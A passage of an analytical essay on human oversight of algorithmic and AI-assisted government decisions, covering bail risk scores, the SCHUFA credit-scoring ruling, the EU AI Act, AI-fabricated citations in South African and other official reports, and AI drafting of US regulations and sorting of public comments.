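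This result comes from different courts and a different tool than the finding that 90% of bail judges did worse than an algorithm, so the two may not conflict. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of the Dane County cases, and commissioners imposed it in only 25%. Some of the commissioners' advantage may have come from a county threshold that was too strict, rather than from skill at telling defendants apart. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear sign that seeing the PSA helped commissioners pick the right recommendations to overrule.

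The full trial gave a similar result. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported that 28% of people in the PSA group committed a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either. The researchers suspect that the PSA ranked people poorly in Dane County and that bail itself rarely prevented misbehavior, since they estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail.

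If that is right, the trial had little chance of finding an effect on crime. For example, if the PSA changed 6% of decisions and 5% of those people responded to bail, it would have altered the outcome in about three cases per 1,000, some for better and some for worse. The error rate is a fairer test of the commissioners' judgment because it doesn't depend on whether bail deters anyone.

### Overrides as judgment and as error

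Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the research does not suggest judges over-rely on risk scores, and they note that judges in Virginia used the score less over time. This is reassuring for anyone worried that judges rubber-stamp the scores, but it doesn't show that judges made good decisions when they departed from them.

On a favourable reading, judges disagree with risk scores because they have information and goals that the formula does not include. A judge can see that a defendant's mother has come to court and offered a room, or can decide that a 19-year-old deserves another chance despite a high score. The second decision is not a mistaken prediction, because the judge may expect the higher risk and accept it. On this view, a low rate of agreement with the scores means that judges are doing their job as validators.

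On an unfavourable reading, discretion mostly adds noise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained an algorithm on bail cases in which judges were legally required to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. They were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk people facing serious ones. In simulations, the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. A model trained only to imitate the judges also outperformed them, presumably because it applied their usual reasoning more consistently.

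Stevenson and Doleac argue that such studies may exaggerate judges' errors, because a judge who is reluctant to jail teenagers will seem bad at prediction. This objection applies to some extent even in bail cases, since judges may avoid jailing young people whatever the law tells them to consider. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed Kleinberg's data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and still estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes. This is much lower than 90%, but it is a minimum and concerns a different question.

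Both readings can be true of the same judges. In Virginia, Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same risk score and recommended sentence. No legitimate aim of sentencing explains this gap, though unrecorded differences between the cases might explain part of it. The discretion that protected young defendants also made racial bias possible. An override rate counts both kinds of departure together, so a court that wants more protection for young defendants and less racial bias has to examine who benefits from its judges' departures and what reasons the judges give.

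### Recommendations as political cover

A judge may also follow a recommendation without believing it. Releasing someone who then commits a serious crime can end a judge's career, while detaining someone harmless rarely attracts attention. A judge who followed a recommendation to release can cite it to defend the decision if the person commits such a crime.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in Kentucky, where bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the predictions had not changed, so the judges were not responding to new information about risk. Albright thinks the recommendations changed the consequences judges faced for certain decisions.

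Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial barely changed. Training about automation bias would probably not have changed this behaviour, since these judges knew how to overrule the algorithm and did so again after the election.

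### When a credit score is the decision

In the European Union, a person's legal rights can depend on whether a human or a formula made a decision about them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

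SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a negative assessment of a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked about the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but would not say how it weighted the different factors, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because any harm came from the lender's independent choice (National Law Review). That argument would have left the applicant with no way to get the refusal fully explained, since the lender did not know the formula and SCHUFA would not have been treated as the decision-maker.

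The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected SCHUFA's argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract (quoted by the law firm Michalsons). The judges relied on the German court's description of the facts, which said that a low score almost always led to a refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2023). They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company has to comply even if nobody complains (Bristows, *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*). They sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to consider whether a German exemption applied, and did not rule that SCHUFA had broken the law.

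Under the ruling, who makes the decision depends on what the lender does in practice, regardless of who signs it. By the same reasoning, the PSA's recommendation would probably not count as the decision in Dane County, where commissioners released nearly half of the people with a cash bail recommendation. But the test has a weakness, because figures like Dane County's don't show why people agree with a recommendation or score. If loan officers refuse 95% of applicants with low scores, they may be copying the score, or they may have read the files and reached the same view. A lender could find out by withholding the score from staff in a random sample of applications and comparing the refusal rates. Without such an experiment, a regulator would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as how long staff spend on each file and whether they can explain their refusals.

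Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. The same score could count as an automated decision when SCHUFA sends it to one bank but only as information when SCHUFA sends it to another, depending on how each bank usually uses scores, which SCHUFA may not be able to see.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies before anyone makes a decision about a particular person. Article 14 requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, overrule the system and stop it. A separate provision requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

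The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and helping judges to interpret facts and apply the law. However, a simple points table like the PSA might not meet the Act's definition of an AI system. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, also postponed the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. Until then, a European borrower who wants to challenge a credit score has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

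A clear explanation of its limits would have helped a Virginia judge who barely knew the tool, but no software feature can remove the pressure of an election. Article 14 also does not require anyone to show that the people overseeing a system improve its results.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, criticizes such rules most directly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green first objects that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, participants who received a risk score made better predictions than those who did not, but worse ones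 than the algorithm alone.

His second objection is that the rules do harm by making doubtful tools seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. Courts have reasoned similarly. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose formula the defendant could not inspect. It did so partly because judges could disregard the score, but it did not require evidence that they could tell when the score was wrong.

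Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification. An agency without evidence that the oversight works would have to change the oversight or give up the algorithm.

The studies of judges only partly support Green. His first objection fits the bail judges whose overrides were no better than random, but it fits less well in Dane County, where following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary bail. A defender of oversight rules could fairly say that the commissioners protected people from a harsh formula. Green could reply that the county had no evidence of this when it introduced the PSA, and that a less strict threshold might have protected the same people.

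Another reply is that human oversight can work under the right conditions, such as the authority, knowledge and motivation described in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. About six of 62 bail judges beat the algorithm, which shows that it is possible, but nobody has shown that training can produce more such judges. This reply therefore does more to support Green's demand for evidence than to meet it.

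Human review also serves purposes that advance approval cannot. A public hearing about a credit formula won't reveal that SCHUFA has confused two people with the same name. The applicant needs someone who will listen, check the file and correct it. Green's proposal allows this kind of review, but a regulator that judged reviewers only by their average accuracy might abolish it.

The hardest practical problem is how long it takes to gather evidence. Dane County began its trial in 2017, and the final report is dated January 2024. A county that waited for such evidence would meanwhile rely on unaided judges, whose decisions nobody had tested to the same standard. Dane County dealt with this by introducing the tool and the trial together, so half the hearings continued as before while researchers collected data.

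## Government policy papers published with nonexistent sources

In South Africa in 2026, fictitious references in a government policy paper passed every stage of government review, including Cabinet approval, and journalists found them two weeks after publication. Many officials read a policy paper before the public does, whereas a judge usually weighs a risk score alone, so an invented source should have less chance of getting through.

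The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) cited sources that did not exist. The draft proposed an AI ethics board, an ombudsperson and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI. The news outlet News24 reported that at least six of its 67 references were to nonexistent articles in real journals. According to The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*, editors at three journals confirmed that they had never published the articles attributed to them. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. According to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he thought the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without verifying them.

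### What each stage of review was for

By late February, the draft had an impact certificate and the agreement of the directors-general, the civil servants who run South Africa's government departments. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) took this as a sign that the draft was ready for public scrutiny. Michalsons dates the certificate to early February. Acts Online's *Draft National Policy on Artificial Intelligence Progresses to Economic Cluster* (2026) lists the committees that still had to consider the draft. The table gives the evident purpose of each stage.

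| Stage | What it was meant to check |
|---|---|
| Drafting and quality assurance in the department | Accuracy and completeness of the text |
| Comments from the minister's office | Substance of the policy |
| Socio-economic impact certification, early February | Likely effects on society and the economy |
| Directors-general, by 24 February | Agreement between departments |
| Briefing to a parliamentary committee, 24 February | Progress and main proposals |
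| Economic cluster committee, then Cabinet cluster committee | Fit with related policies and readiness for Cabinet |
| Cabinet, 25 March and 1 April | Whether to seek public comment |
| Signature on 9 April, publication on 10 April | Formal authority to publish |
| Public comment, due to end on 10 June | Objections and improvements |

After the first stage, nobody clearly had the job of opening the sources. Malatsi told MPs in May that his ministry had not verified each reference and that nobody had raised concerns about them at any stage (ITWeb reported the hearing). He was blunter by September, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. That month he also said his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft onwards, according to Schutters (2026) in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. Both statements can be true, because a reader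 can argue with a draft's proposals at length without checking its sources.

Adding reviewers helps catch fake references only if the reviewers open the sources. If six reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of noticing a fake reference, all six would miss it about 12% of the time (0.7 to the sixth power). A long series of approvals may also make checking less likely, since each person can assume that someone earlier has done it.

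Nkosinathi Ndlovu of TechCentral argues that verifying citations takes little effort, and that it doesn't happen because no rule requires it. He thinks a junior official could do part of the work in an afternoon. His estimate is about right for this list if the official only confirms that each source exists. Of the 67 entries, 28 are comments that organisations and individuals sent to the government, which the department could find in its own files. Checking the other 39 for five minutes each would take three and a quarter hours. Confirming that every source supports the text would take much longer.

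The reference list also had clues about where to start checking. Only about 18 entries are journal articles or conference papers, so six fictitious articles would be a third of them. Seven of the 18 concern AI ethics or law in Africa, and none of the seven has a link or digital identifier. Three of the seven are the articles that the editors said they had never published. Genuine references often lack links too, so the missing links don't prove that the other four are fictitious. But a careful reader would have most wanted to see these seven articles, because the department wanted a policy suited to local conditions.

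### Suspensions and a long delay

Malatsi at first only inferred that AI had produced the references. In May the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told MPs that officials had used ChatGPT to edit the document. She said the department had traced the fictitious references to their origin, but she would not give details until its investigation ended. BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy* quotes the department as blaming "the irresponsible use of AI tools".

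The department suspended two officials during the investigation, and some MPs feared that they would become scapegoats. That fear was reasonable because, by Malatsi's own account, the department had no procedure for catching invented references, whoever added them. He told MPs that staff must disclose their use of AI, and that the department also needs a way to verify documents when they don't. The second measure matters more, because a person who opens every source will find an invented one whether or not anyone has admitted using AI. The department has since begun to enforce an internal policy on AI use, ITWeb reported.

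Malatsi also appointed seven unpaid experts to review the draft. Their tasks include recommending credible sources to replace the fictitious ones, according to The Citizen. This could leave false claims in the draft with real citations, since someone looking for an article to support an existing sentence will often find one, whether or not the sentence is true. The experts could also recommend revising or removing parts of the draft, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral (2026), which would let them avoid this problem.

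The draft had no legal force, unlike a regulation written with AI, so withdrawing it mainly caused delay. Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), and a notice dated 12 June made it official, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The department first promised a new draft for comment in January 2027. By the end of October, the date had moved to March 2027 at the earliest, according to Whitehead's *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (2026). In November, the officials rewriting the draft told MPs that they had no mandate to brief them, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The failure to check the references, which would have taken an afternoon, has therefore delayed public consultation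 by about 11 months.

### The Home Affairs white paper

Within days of the withdrawal, News24 found a much worse reference list in a second South African paper, a revised white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees. Cabinet had approved this one too. The journalists checked 148 references and found that 102 (69%) were fake or did not exist, according to allAfrica. Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026) confirms that the department learned of the problem from News24.

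The Department of Home Affairs suspended a chief director and announced that it would suspend a director involved in the drafting. Its statement, *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*, describes the references as apparent AI hallucinations, an inference about their origin. It hired one law firm to manage the disciplinary process and another to review every policy document the department had produced since 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The department also promised to add AI checks and declarations to its approval process.

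Home Affairs withdrew only the reference list and kept the policy. Its initial review suggested that someone had generated the references and attached them afterwards, because the text did not cite them. The communications department had withdrawn its whole draft, although some of its fictitious references may have been equally unrelated to the text. The draft's first 24 footnotes mostly support definitions of AI and its methods, and cite none of the three articles that the editors disowned. The passages proposing the ethics board, the ombudsperson and the insurance fund have no footnotes.

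Timing may explain the different responses better than principle does. One department was still asking for comments, while the other would have had to reopen a position that Cabinet had already adopted.

### Reports from Australia, Canada, the United States and the World Bank

In July 2025 an Australian government department published a 237-page report on the welfare system by the consulting firm Deloitte, which it had paid about US$290,000. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book outside her field that he had never heard of. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, says the report also cited nonexistent research and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte removed the false material, disclosed that it had used Azure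 OpenAI, a Microsoft service that runs OpenAI's models, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee, though Senator Barbara Pocock wanted a full refund.

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid nearly $1.6 million for a second Deloitte report, a 526-page study of its health care. The Independent, a local news outlet, found invented papers in it, some attributed to real researchers who had never worked together. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, quotes Deloitte Canada's reply that AI did not write the report but was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". The firm said it was correcting the citations and stood by its recommendations. In late November 2025 the report was still online, and nobody had announced a refund.

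The US government's *Make Our Children Healthy Again* assessment, published in May 2025, cited studies that did not exist and misattributed others. After the news site NOTUS first reported the nonexistent studies, the health department corrected what it called minor citation and formatting errors but did not admit using AI. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from Stanford University's CISAC, reports that the *Washington Post* found a marker associated with OpenAI's tools in dozens of the footnotes. The marker is better evidence of AI use than a fake title, which a careless person could also produce. But it shows only that someone got a citation from an AI tool, not that AI wrote the surrounding text.

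Muhammad Azam, a researcher in Lahore, studies predatory journals, which publish almost anything for a fee. He heard in a WhatsApp group for sports scientists in Pakistan that a 2025 World Bank report on obesity in South Asia cited some of these journals, and when he looked more closely he found other problems. Retraction Watch's *World Bank report 'removed for review' of nonexistent references* says the site's staff then reviewed 148 references to academic articles and found that 14 of the articles did not exist. The Bank took the report down and said it would republish it with a note on any corrections. Neither the Bank nor the report's authors explained the references, so AI use is suspected but not confirmed.

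### Whether a finding survives a false source

Deloitte said that its changes to the Australian report "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations". This could be true. A consultant who knows a field may reach a sound conclusion from experience and real documents, then carelessly ask an AI for footnotes. An AI can also garble the reference to a real study that someone has read. In both cases, finding the mistake doesn't make the conclusion any less sound.

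Deloitte may not want to admit it, but its defence implies that either readers should be less sure of the findings or the client paid for footnotes that didn't support them. Suppose a finding starts at even odds, and five independent studies each double those odds. The odds are then 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. If two of the studies don't exist, the odds fall to 8 to 1, or about 89%. The finding is still likely to be true, but readers' confidence in it should fall unless the false studies never supported it.

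False sources also cast doubt on the genuine ones. Reading the research first tests a conclusion because the research might contradict it, whereas looking for a source that agrees with a conclusion already written hardly tests it. Even a real study found this way shows only that some study agrees. Daily Maverick made a similar point about the South African draft, arguing that a language model asked to justify a policy will invent evidence that mirrors the assumptions in the prompt. A reader can't tell from a finished report whether the evidence or the conclusion came first, but an invented source is a reason to suspect that the conclusion did.

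Deloitte Canada's explanation does not remove the suspicion. Using AI "to support" citations might mean tidying up references to papers staff had read, or finding papers to back up sentences they had already written.

The defence is weakest when a source supplies a number. The Independent found that Deloitte had used made-up papers to draw conclusions for cost-effectiveness analyses in the Canadian report. In a hypothetical example, a virtual-care scheme costs $1 million a year and handles 25,000 appointments. If a paper puts the saving at $50 per appointment, the scheme appears to save $1.25 million and pay for itself, but if the true saving is $30, it saves only $750,000 and loses money. An analyst who deletes the paper has to find another estimate and redo the calculation, and at least one recommendation would probably change.

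Deloitte could support its claim by publishing a table that lists each false reference, the statement it was attached to, and the genuine source, if there was one. Dated drafts would show whether the evidence or the conclusion came first. An outside analyst could rerun any calculation that used an invented figure. Without something like this, clients have to rely on the word of a firm that has a strong interest in its claim being believed.

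False references can undermine policy proposals less than they undermine calculations, because proposals depend partly on values and on what the public wants. Home Affairs said that its measures came from public consultation and work across departments. If the references really were an afterthought, the fake ones don't undermine the policies, but the paper included a long list of research that nobody had used to write it.

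Malatsi's argument was weaker. He told MPs that much of his draft's substance had not been widely contested before journalists exposed the nonexistent references. But by then the draft had been public for only two weeks of a two-month comment period, so many potential critics had probably not read it yet.

### Papers that nobody has checked

In all six cases, people outside the organisation found the errors. As with fake citations in court, such cases can't show how often internal review fails. Finding the errors also depended on who happened to be reading. Rudge knew his colleague's work, and Azam recognised the journals.

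Even within the known cases, the counts are hard to compare.

| Paper | References | Fake or not found |
|---|---|---|
| South African AI policy | 67 | At least 6 (9%) |
| Home Affairs white paper | 148 checked | 102 (69%) |
| World Bank report, academic articles | 148 checked | 14 (9%) |
| World Bank report, other sources | 32 checked | At least 14 (44%) |

The figure for the AI policy is a minimum, because nobody has publicly confirmed that the other 61 references are genuine. The World Bank report cited 218 reports, policy documents and news articles, of which Retraction Watch checked 32. If those 32 were typical, about 95 of the 218 would be impossible to find, but Retraction Watch may have started with the most suspicious ones. Some of the missing sources could be real documents that have since moved or disappeared from the web.

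Searching a whole collection of papers gives a more reliable rate. The Next Web reports that GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, analysed more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found hallucinated citations in at least 53, or roughly 1.3%. That rate may not apply to government papers, which have different authors and reviewers.

The Home Affairs review could produce a rate for one department if the law firm publishes how many documents it examined and how many had invented references. Because the review goes back to 2022, it could also show whether the problem has grown. It would be even more useful if the lawyers asked the officials who wrote each paper which of the genuine sources they had read before deciding what to recommend.

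## AI in drafting regulations and reading public comments

Checking the references in a policy paper is easier than judging whether officials chose a good policy. Even when every reference is correct, the drafters may have overlooked a better option or ignored the one public comment that should have changed the regulation. This problem arises when governments use AI to draft regulations, as the US Department of Transportation plans to do with Google's Gemini, or to sort public comments, as the UK government does with a tool called Consult.

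### The Transportation Department's plan

In December 2025, more than 100 of the department's employees, including senior lawyers and rule writers, watched a demonstration of Gemini. The following month, ProPublica reported that the presenter expected Gemini to do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, based on department records and interviews with six employees. The presenter took a topic from the audience, typed in keywords and got something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces and explains a planned rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the actual text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

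At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said Gemini should produce a draft in about 20 minutes. A complete draft should be ready within 30 days of the first idea for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews important regulations for the White House. "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ," Zerzan said, according to notes of the meeting. "We want good enough."

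Some staff were alarmed. The department's rules help keep aircraft in the air and gas pipelines from exploding, and writing them takes knowledge of the subject, the statutes and earlier court decisions. One employee thought the presenter wanted staff to "proofread this machine product". Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers.

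Regulations can take years, and people may die before a useful safety rule takes effect. Faster drafting could help, but only if staff can review the drafts as quickly as they are produced. If each draft takes 20 minutes to generate, one employee could produce 24 in an eight-hour day. If a proper review takes two weeks, one reviewer would need 48 weeks to check them all. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, argues in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that agencies should generate only as much text as their staff can check.

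The 80–90% target doesn't show how much judgment staff would keep. They could still make most of the important decisions if they spent their 10–20% at the start, deciding what problem to solve and which solutions to compare. But the presenter seems to have put their part at the end.

### Plans and practice since January

The evidence that the department has carried out the plan is much weaker than the evidence that it made one.

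| Use of AI | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini does 80–90% of the work on rules | Attendee's memory of the demonstration | Plan |
| Drafts in 20 minutes, 30 days to OIRA | Account of a leadership meeting | Target |
| AI drafted an aviation rule | One employee briefed on the matter | Reported practice, rule not named |
| AI sorts comments and detects their sentiment | The department's AI use plans | Reported use |
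| An employee validates AI results in final documents | Written order | Requirement, not proof of practice |

Before the demonstration, the Department of Transportation's AI strategy, *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, had already proposed "AI-assisted rulemaking" and a tool for analysing public comments. Lee (2026) writes in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the department was using AI agents on comments by August 2026. The department's public list of AI projects, the *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), covers only October to mid-November 2025, so it can't show whether rule writers started using Gemini after the demonstration.

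The clearest change is in written policy. In an order headed 26 August 2026, the Department of Transportation (2026) requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used in a final action document. The order carries the secretary's signature, but its effective date still reads "JULY XX, 2026". It does not define validation or specify how long a reviewer should have. It also may not cover proposed rules, because they are not final, even though an agency usually makes its main choices before it publishes a proposal.

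Under the same order, the department keeps AI prompts and outputs for seven days, except for official records, which staff must store elsewhere. On Zerzan's timetable, a prompt from the first day could be deleted about three weeks before the draft reached OIRA. Ascher recommends giving reviewers the prompts because the wording of a request can influence the answer. A reviewer who saw only a polished draft might not know whether the writer had asked the AI to justify repealing a rule or to compare ways of improving it.

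### Choices that are hard to reopen

A well-written rule can still rest on a bad decision. In 1981 the US road safety agency cancelled a requirement for new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers were planning to fit mostly automatic belts that people could easily detach, and the agency doubted that these would save many lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court found the cancellation arbitrary, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. A proofreader could have checked every sentence of the agency's explanation without noticing that this option was missing.

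An AI draft can omit an option in the same way. What a late reviewer can do about it depends on the choice.

| Choice | What a draft can settle early | What a late reviewer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | Whether the aim is better belts or fewer deaths | Object, but a new aim usually means starting again |
| The alternatives | Which options get a full analysis | Choose among them; adding one takes new research |
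| Costs and benefits | Assumptions, such as how many people will wear belts | Change the figures, if the assumptions are visible |
| Replies to comments | Which objections appear in the summary | Improve a reply, but not answer an objection the summary omits |
| The wording | Definitions, deadlines and exceptions | Change most of it, within the chosen policy |

Publishing the proposal narrows the agency's choices further. Courts require a final rule to be a logical outgrowth of the proposed one, so an agency that adds a very different option after the comment period may have to publish a new proposal and invite comments again. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, observe that agencies essentially finish many rules before they invite comments, and then use the final version to prepare for lawsuits. The best time for a person to exercise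 judgment is therefore before Gemini writes the first draft.

### When deleting a rule is the default

In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led, introduced an AI tool called SweetREX, built mainly on Gemini, at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). According to Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, by two critics of the programme, DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of HUD's regulations. Staff reviewed the tool's recommendations and had to justify any disagreement in writing. Documents that FedScoop described presented eliminating regulations as "the default case".

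HUD told the Washington Post that it did not intend the technology to replace employees' judgment, according to The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations*. Employees could disagree, but agreeing took less work, so inertia favoured deletion. In the labelling experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report*, extra effort discouraged corrections, and defending a housing rule in writing takes far more effort than changing a label. The Supreme Court made a related point in *State Farm*, where it expected inertia to keep many automatic seat belts fastened.

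An elected government may legitimately want fewer rules and ask officials to defend the ones they would keep. But if officials only have to explain decisions to keep a rule, a high rate of agreement with the AI is poor evidence that they found its advice convincing. HUD could have made the rate more informative by requiring a short reason for every decision.

*Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright*, by the campaign group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, defends a narrower use, in which AI searches the whole regulatory code for rules that are duplicated or depart from their statutes and flags them for staff. This is easier to check, because an official can put two supposedly duplicate rules side by side. It doesn't help with rules the AI misses, but staff would also have to find those rules if they searched by hand.

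### What the law requires of an agency's reasoning

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that the Court applied in *State Farm*, generally requires agencies to publish proposed rules, consider comments and explain their final decisions. Courts can set aside a rule as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if the agency overlooked an important aspect of the problem, relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. An invented fact or a missing alternative can therefore lead a court to set aside a rule, whether the error was an AI's or a person's.

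It is less clear how a court would treat a rule if its published reasons are good but an AI produced them and officials merely approved them. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, argue that such a rule would probably be unlawful. The APA lets agencies act only after considering the relevant material, and courts expect them to reason through the problem. Ascher and Lewis doubt that an official could do this in the 12 minutes that DOGE proposed for reviewing an AI-written deregulatory proposal. They also note that agencies using mathematical models must explain the models' assumptions and defend the method. By analogy, an agency using a language model would have to explain how it chose and prompted the model and why it trusts the results.

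Jones and Ünel expect the APA to constrain AI much less. They think that if the final rule weighs the evidence, considers alternatives and answers the significant comments, a court is unlikely to ask how the agency used AI unless something else makes the judge suspicious. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) accepts that courts have not tested the arguments against rubber-stamping.

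Jones and Ünel's prediction seems more likely, because judges are reluctant to question officials about their thinking and normally see only the rule and the agency's record. If so, the law gives agencies a strong reason to publish good reasoning but a weaker reason to do the reasoning themselves. Evidence from outside the record, such as notes of a general counsel asking for "good enough" rules, could change the result in a particular case. Members of the public can ask for such evidence in their comments. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, describes a comment that asked a federal agency for its prompts, the AI's outputs and the checks staff had made. He thinks agencies probably have to give a reasoned reply to such requests, though they may not have to disclose everything.

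Another objection is that nobody can trace how a language model reaches its conclusions. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, raised it at a panel covered in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). The objection is weaker when an official checks the AI's stated reasons against the evidence and adopts them as the agency's own. Officials do the same with a junior colleague's memo, although they can't trace how the colleague reached its conclusions. But if the AI also selected the evidence, the objection is stronger because the official may never see what it left out.

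Jones and Ünel suggest that an agency would be in a stronger legal position if it chose among three standards proposed by an AI than if the AI proposed only one and the agency adopted it. The official then has a real choice, but only among the options the AI listed. For example, three versions of a seat belt rule would not have led anyone to consider airbags. Officials could reduce the risk of missing options by writing down their own before they read the AI's.

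### Sorting American comments

Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told the same panel that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories. A fair test would compare AI with that process, or with the contractors who now summarise comments for agencies, because senior officials did not read every comment before AI was introduced.

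A summary of public comments has to preserve those that matter legally, which are not always the most common. Lee reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each comment supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. Counting these labels shows how commenters feel, but the agency must answer the significant points they raise. One engineer's letter may show that a required valve fails in cold weather, even if ten thousand copies of a form letter add nothing beyond the first copy.

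HUD (2026) released slides describing software that groups hundreds of thousands of comments into arguments within minutes, so that staff can select the arguments they think belong in the final rule. The slides were a pitch and don't show that anyone worked this way. Officials would still have a real decision to make, but they would never see an argument missing from the groups. Ascher and Lewis cite a federal appeals court's warning that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach an agency's duty to consider comments. They also report that DOGE proposed 0.01 seconds of review per comment, or less than 17 minutes for 100,000 comments.

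In *Some First Principles*, Ascher proposes that agencies should not use AI for a task when checking the result would take as much work as doing the task. A lawyer can check an AI's claim that a rule is consistent with one court decision, but would struggle to check the same claim about all court decisions. Summarizing comments may fail this test too, since the surest way to find a missing argument is to read the comments. Ascher suggests running the AI on comments about old rules and comparing its summaries with the agency's analysis. The most useful old rules might be those that courts struck down because the agency missed or failed to answer a particular comment, since a judge has already identified what a good summary had to include.

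### How Consult sorts responses

The UK government's Incubator for AI built Consult to analyse public consultations. For each question, the AI reads the answers and proposes themes, such as "licences would cost too much". Officials review and sign off the themes, and the AI then matches each answer to those that fit. Officials can examine the results on a dashboard by searching the answers and filtering them by theme.

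The Scottish Government provided the first live test, with a consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures that don't involve surgery. It received responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations between December 2024 and February 2025, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) compared Consult's matching with the judgments of expert reviewers and reported an F1 score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. For theme labels, the score is

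F1 = 2 × labels in common ÷ (Consult's labels + reviewers' labels)

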